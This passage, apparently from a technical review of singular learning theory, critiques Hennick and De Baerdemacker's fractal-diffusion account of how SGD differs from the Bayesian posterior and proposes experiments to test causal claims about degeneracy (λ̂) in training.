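Hennick and De Baerdemacker use their porous-material picture of training to derive the difference between SGD and the posterior from λ itself. In ordinary diffusion, a particle's distance from its starting point grows as the square root of time. Late in training, weights usually move more slowly. To capture this, they treat the low-loss region as a fractal and model the distance R as

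R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)),

where the spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly SGD spreads through the accessible low-loss region. In their theory, the steady distribution in a region is proportional to exp(−L/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale at which one views the landscape. D acts as a temperature that differs between regions. At ξ = 0.5, it is 2 where λ/d_s = 1.5 and 4 where λ/d_s = 2.

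The power law explained at least 98% of the variation in the movement of language and image models. But this doesn't test the role of λ, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtained d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ̂. The fit would have been equally good with any other positive number in place of λ̂. Their prediction that d_s is at most λ is equivalent to predicting that the exponent is at most ½, which is true of any movement no faster than ordinary diffusion. For the two ResNet image models the exponent was only 0.004, so a tenfold increase in time would increase the distance by less than 1%.

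Their comparison with the posterior is more informative. They trained many identical networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, drew approximate posterior samples with Langevin dynamics, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they corrected the SGD frequencies with their formula, the two distributions agreed almost perfectly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would mean identical distributions). However, they chose ξ to make the theory match the SGD results. A stronger test would fix ξ on one dataset and predict the cluster frequencies on another. The theory also assumes that SGD reaches an approximate steady state, and they acknowledge that label noise could prevent this.

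### Experiments that would separate the claims

The compression, transformer and grokking results concern correlation. In the timing experiment, Lakkapragada assumes that the free energy governs training but doesn't manipulate the free energy. Only the toy autoencoder, the counts of learned functions and the crescent experiment compare SGD with a posterior. None of these studies changed a network's degeneracy while keeping its function fixed, so the causal claim remains largely untested.

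The exact value of λ can't determine the path of gradient descent. An arbitrarily small change to the loss can change λ by a large amount, as when adding a tiny quadratic term to a⁴ turns its minimum into an ordinary quadratic one. But over a fixed number of training steps, a small enough change to the loss barely changes the path. Degeneracy can still have a causal effect through directions that are nearly flat at the scale training explores, and λ̂ measures this near-flatness.

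One could test this by training networks on a new task from several parameter settings that compute the same function and have the same Hessian trace but different values of λ̂. Idle neurons make such settings possible. If the networks learned at different speeds, in the order λ̂ predicts, neither curvature nor initial behaviour could explain the result. Matching the sizes of the weights and the initial gradients would rule out two other explanations.

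Changing the learning rate of one layer could test the sampling claim. Quadrupling that rate is equivalent to writing the layer's weights as w = 2u and training u at the original rate. Carrying the prior over to the new coordinates leaves λ and the posterior probability of every function unchanged. A shift in how often SGD finds each solution would therefore measure the optimiser's contribution.

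In the toy autoencoder, one could also repeat training at dataset sizes from 100 to 2,000, using both ordinary SGD and SGD with added Gaussian noise. A switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 600–700 examples under both methods would strongly support the sampling claim for this model. If only the runs with added noise switched, the noise of ordinary SGD would be the likely reason the other runs did not. If neither switched, the cause could be a barrier or too little training time, and longer runs starting from the hexagon would help show whether the pentagon is stable or just difficult to leave.
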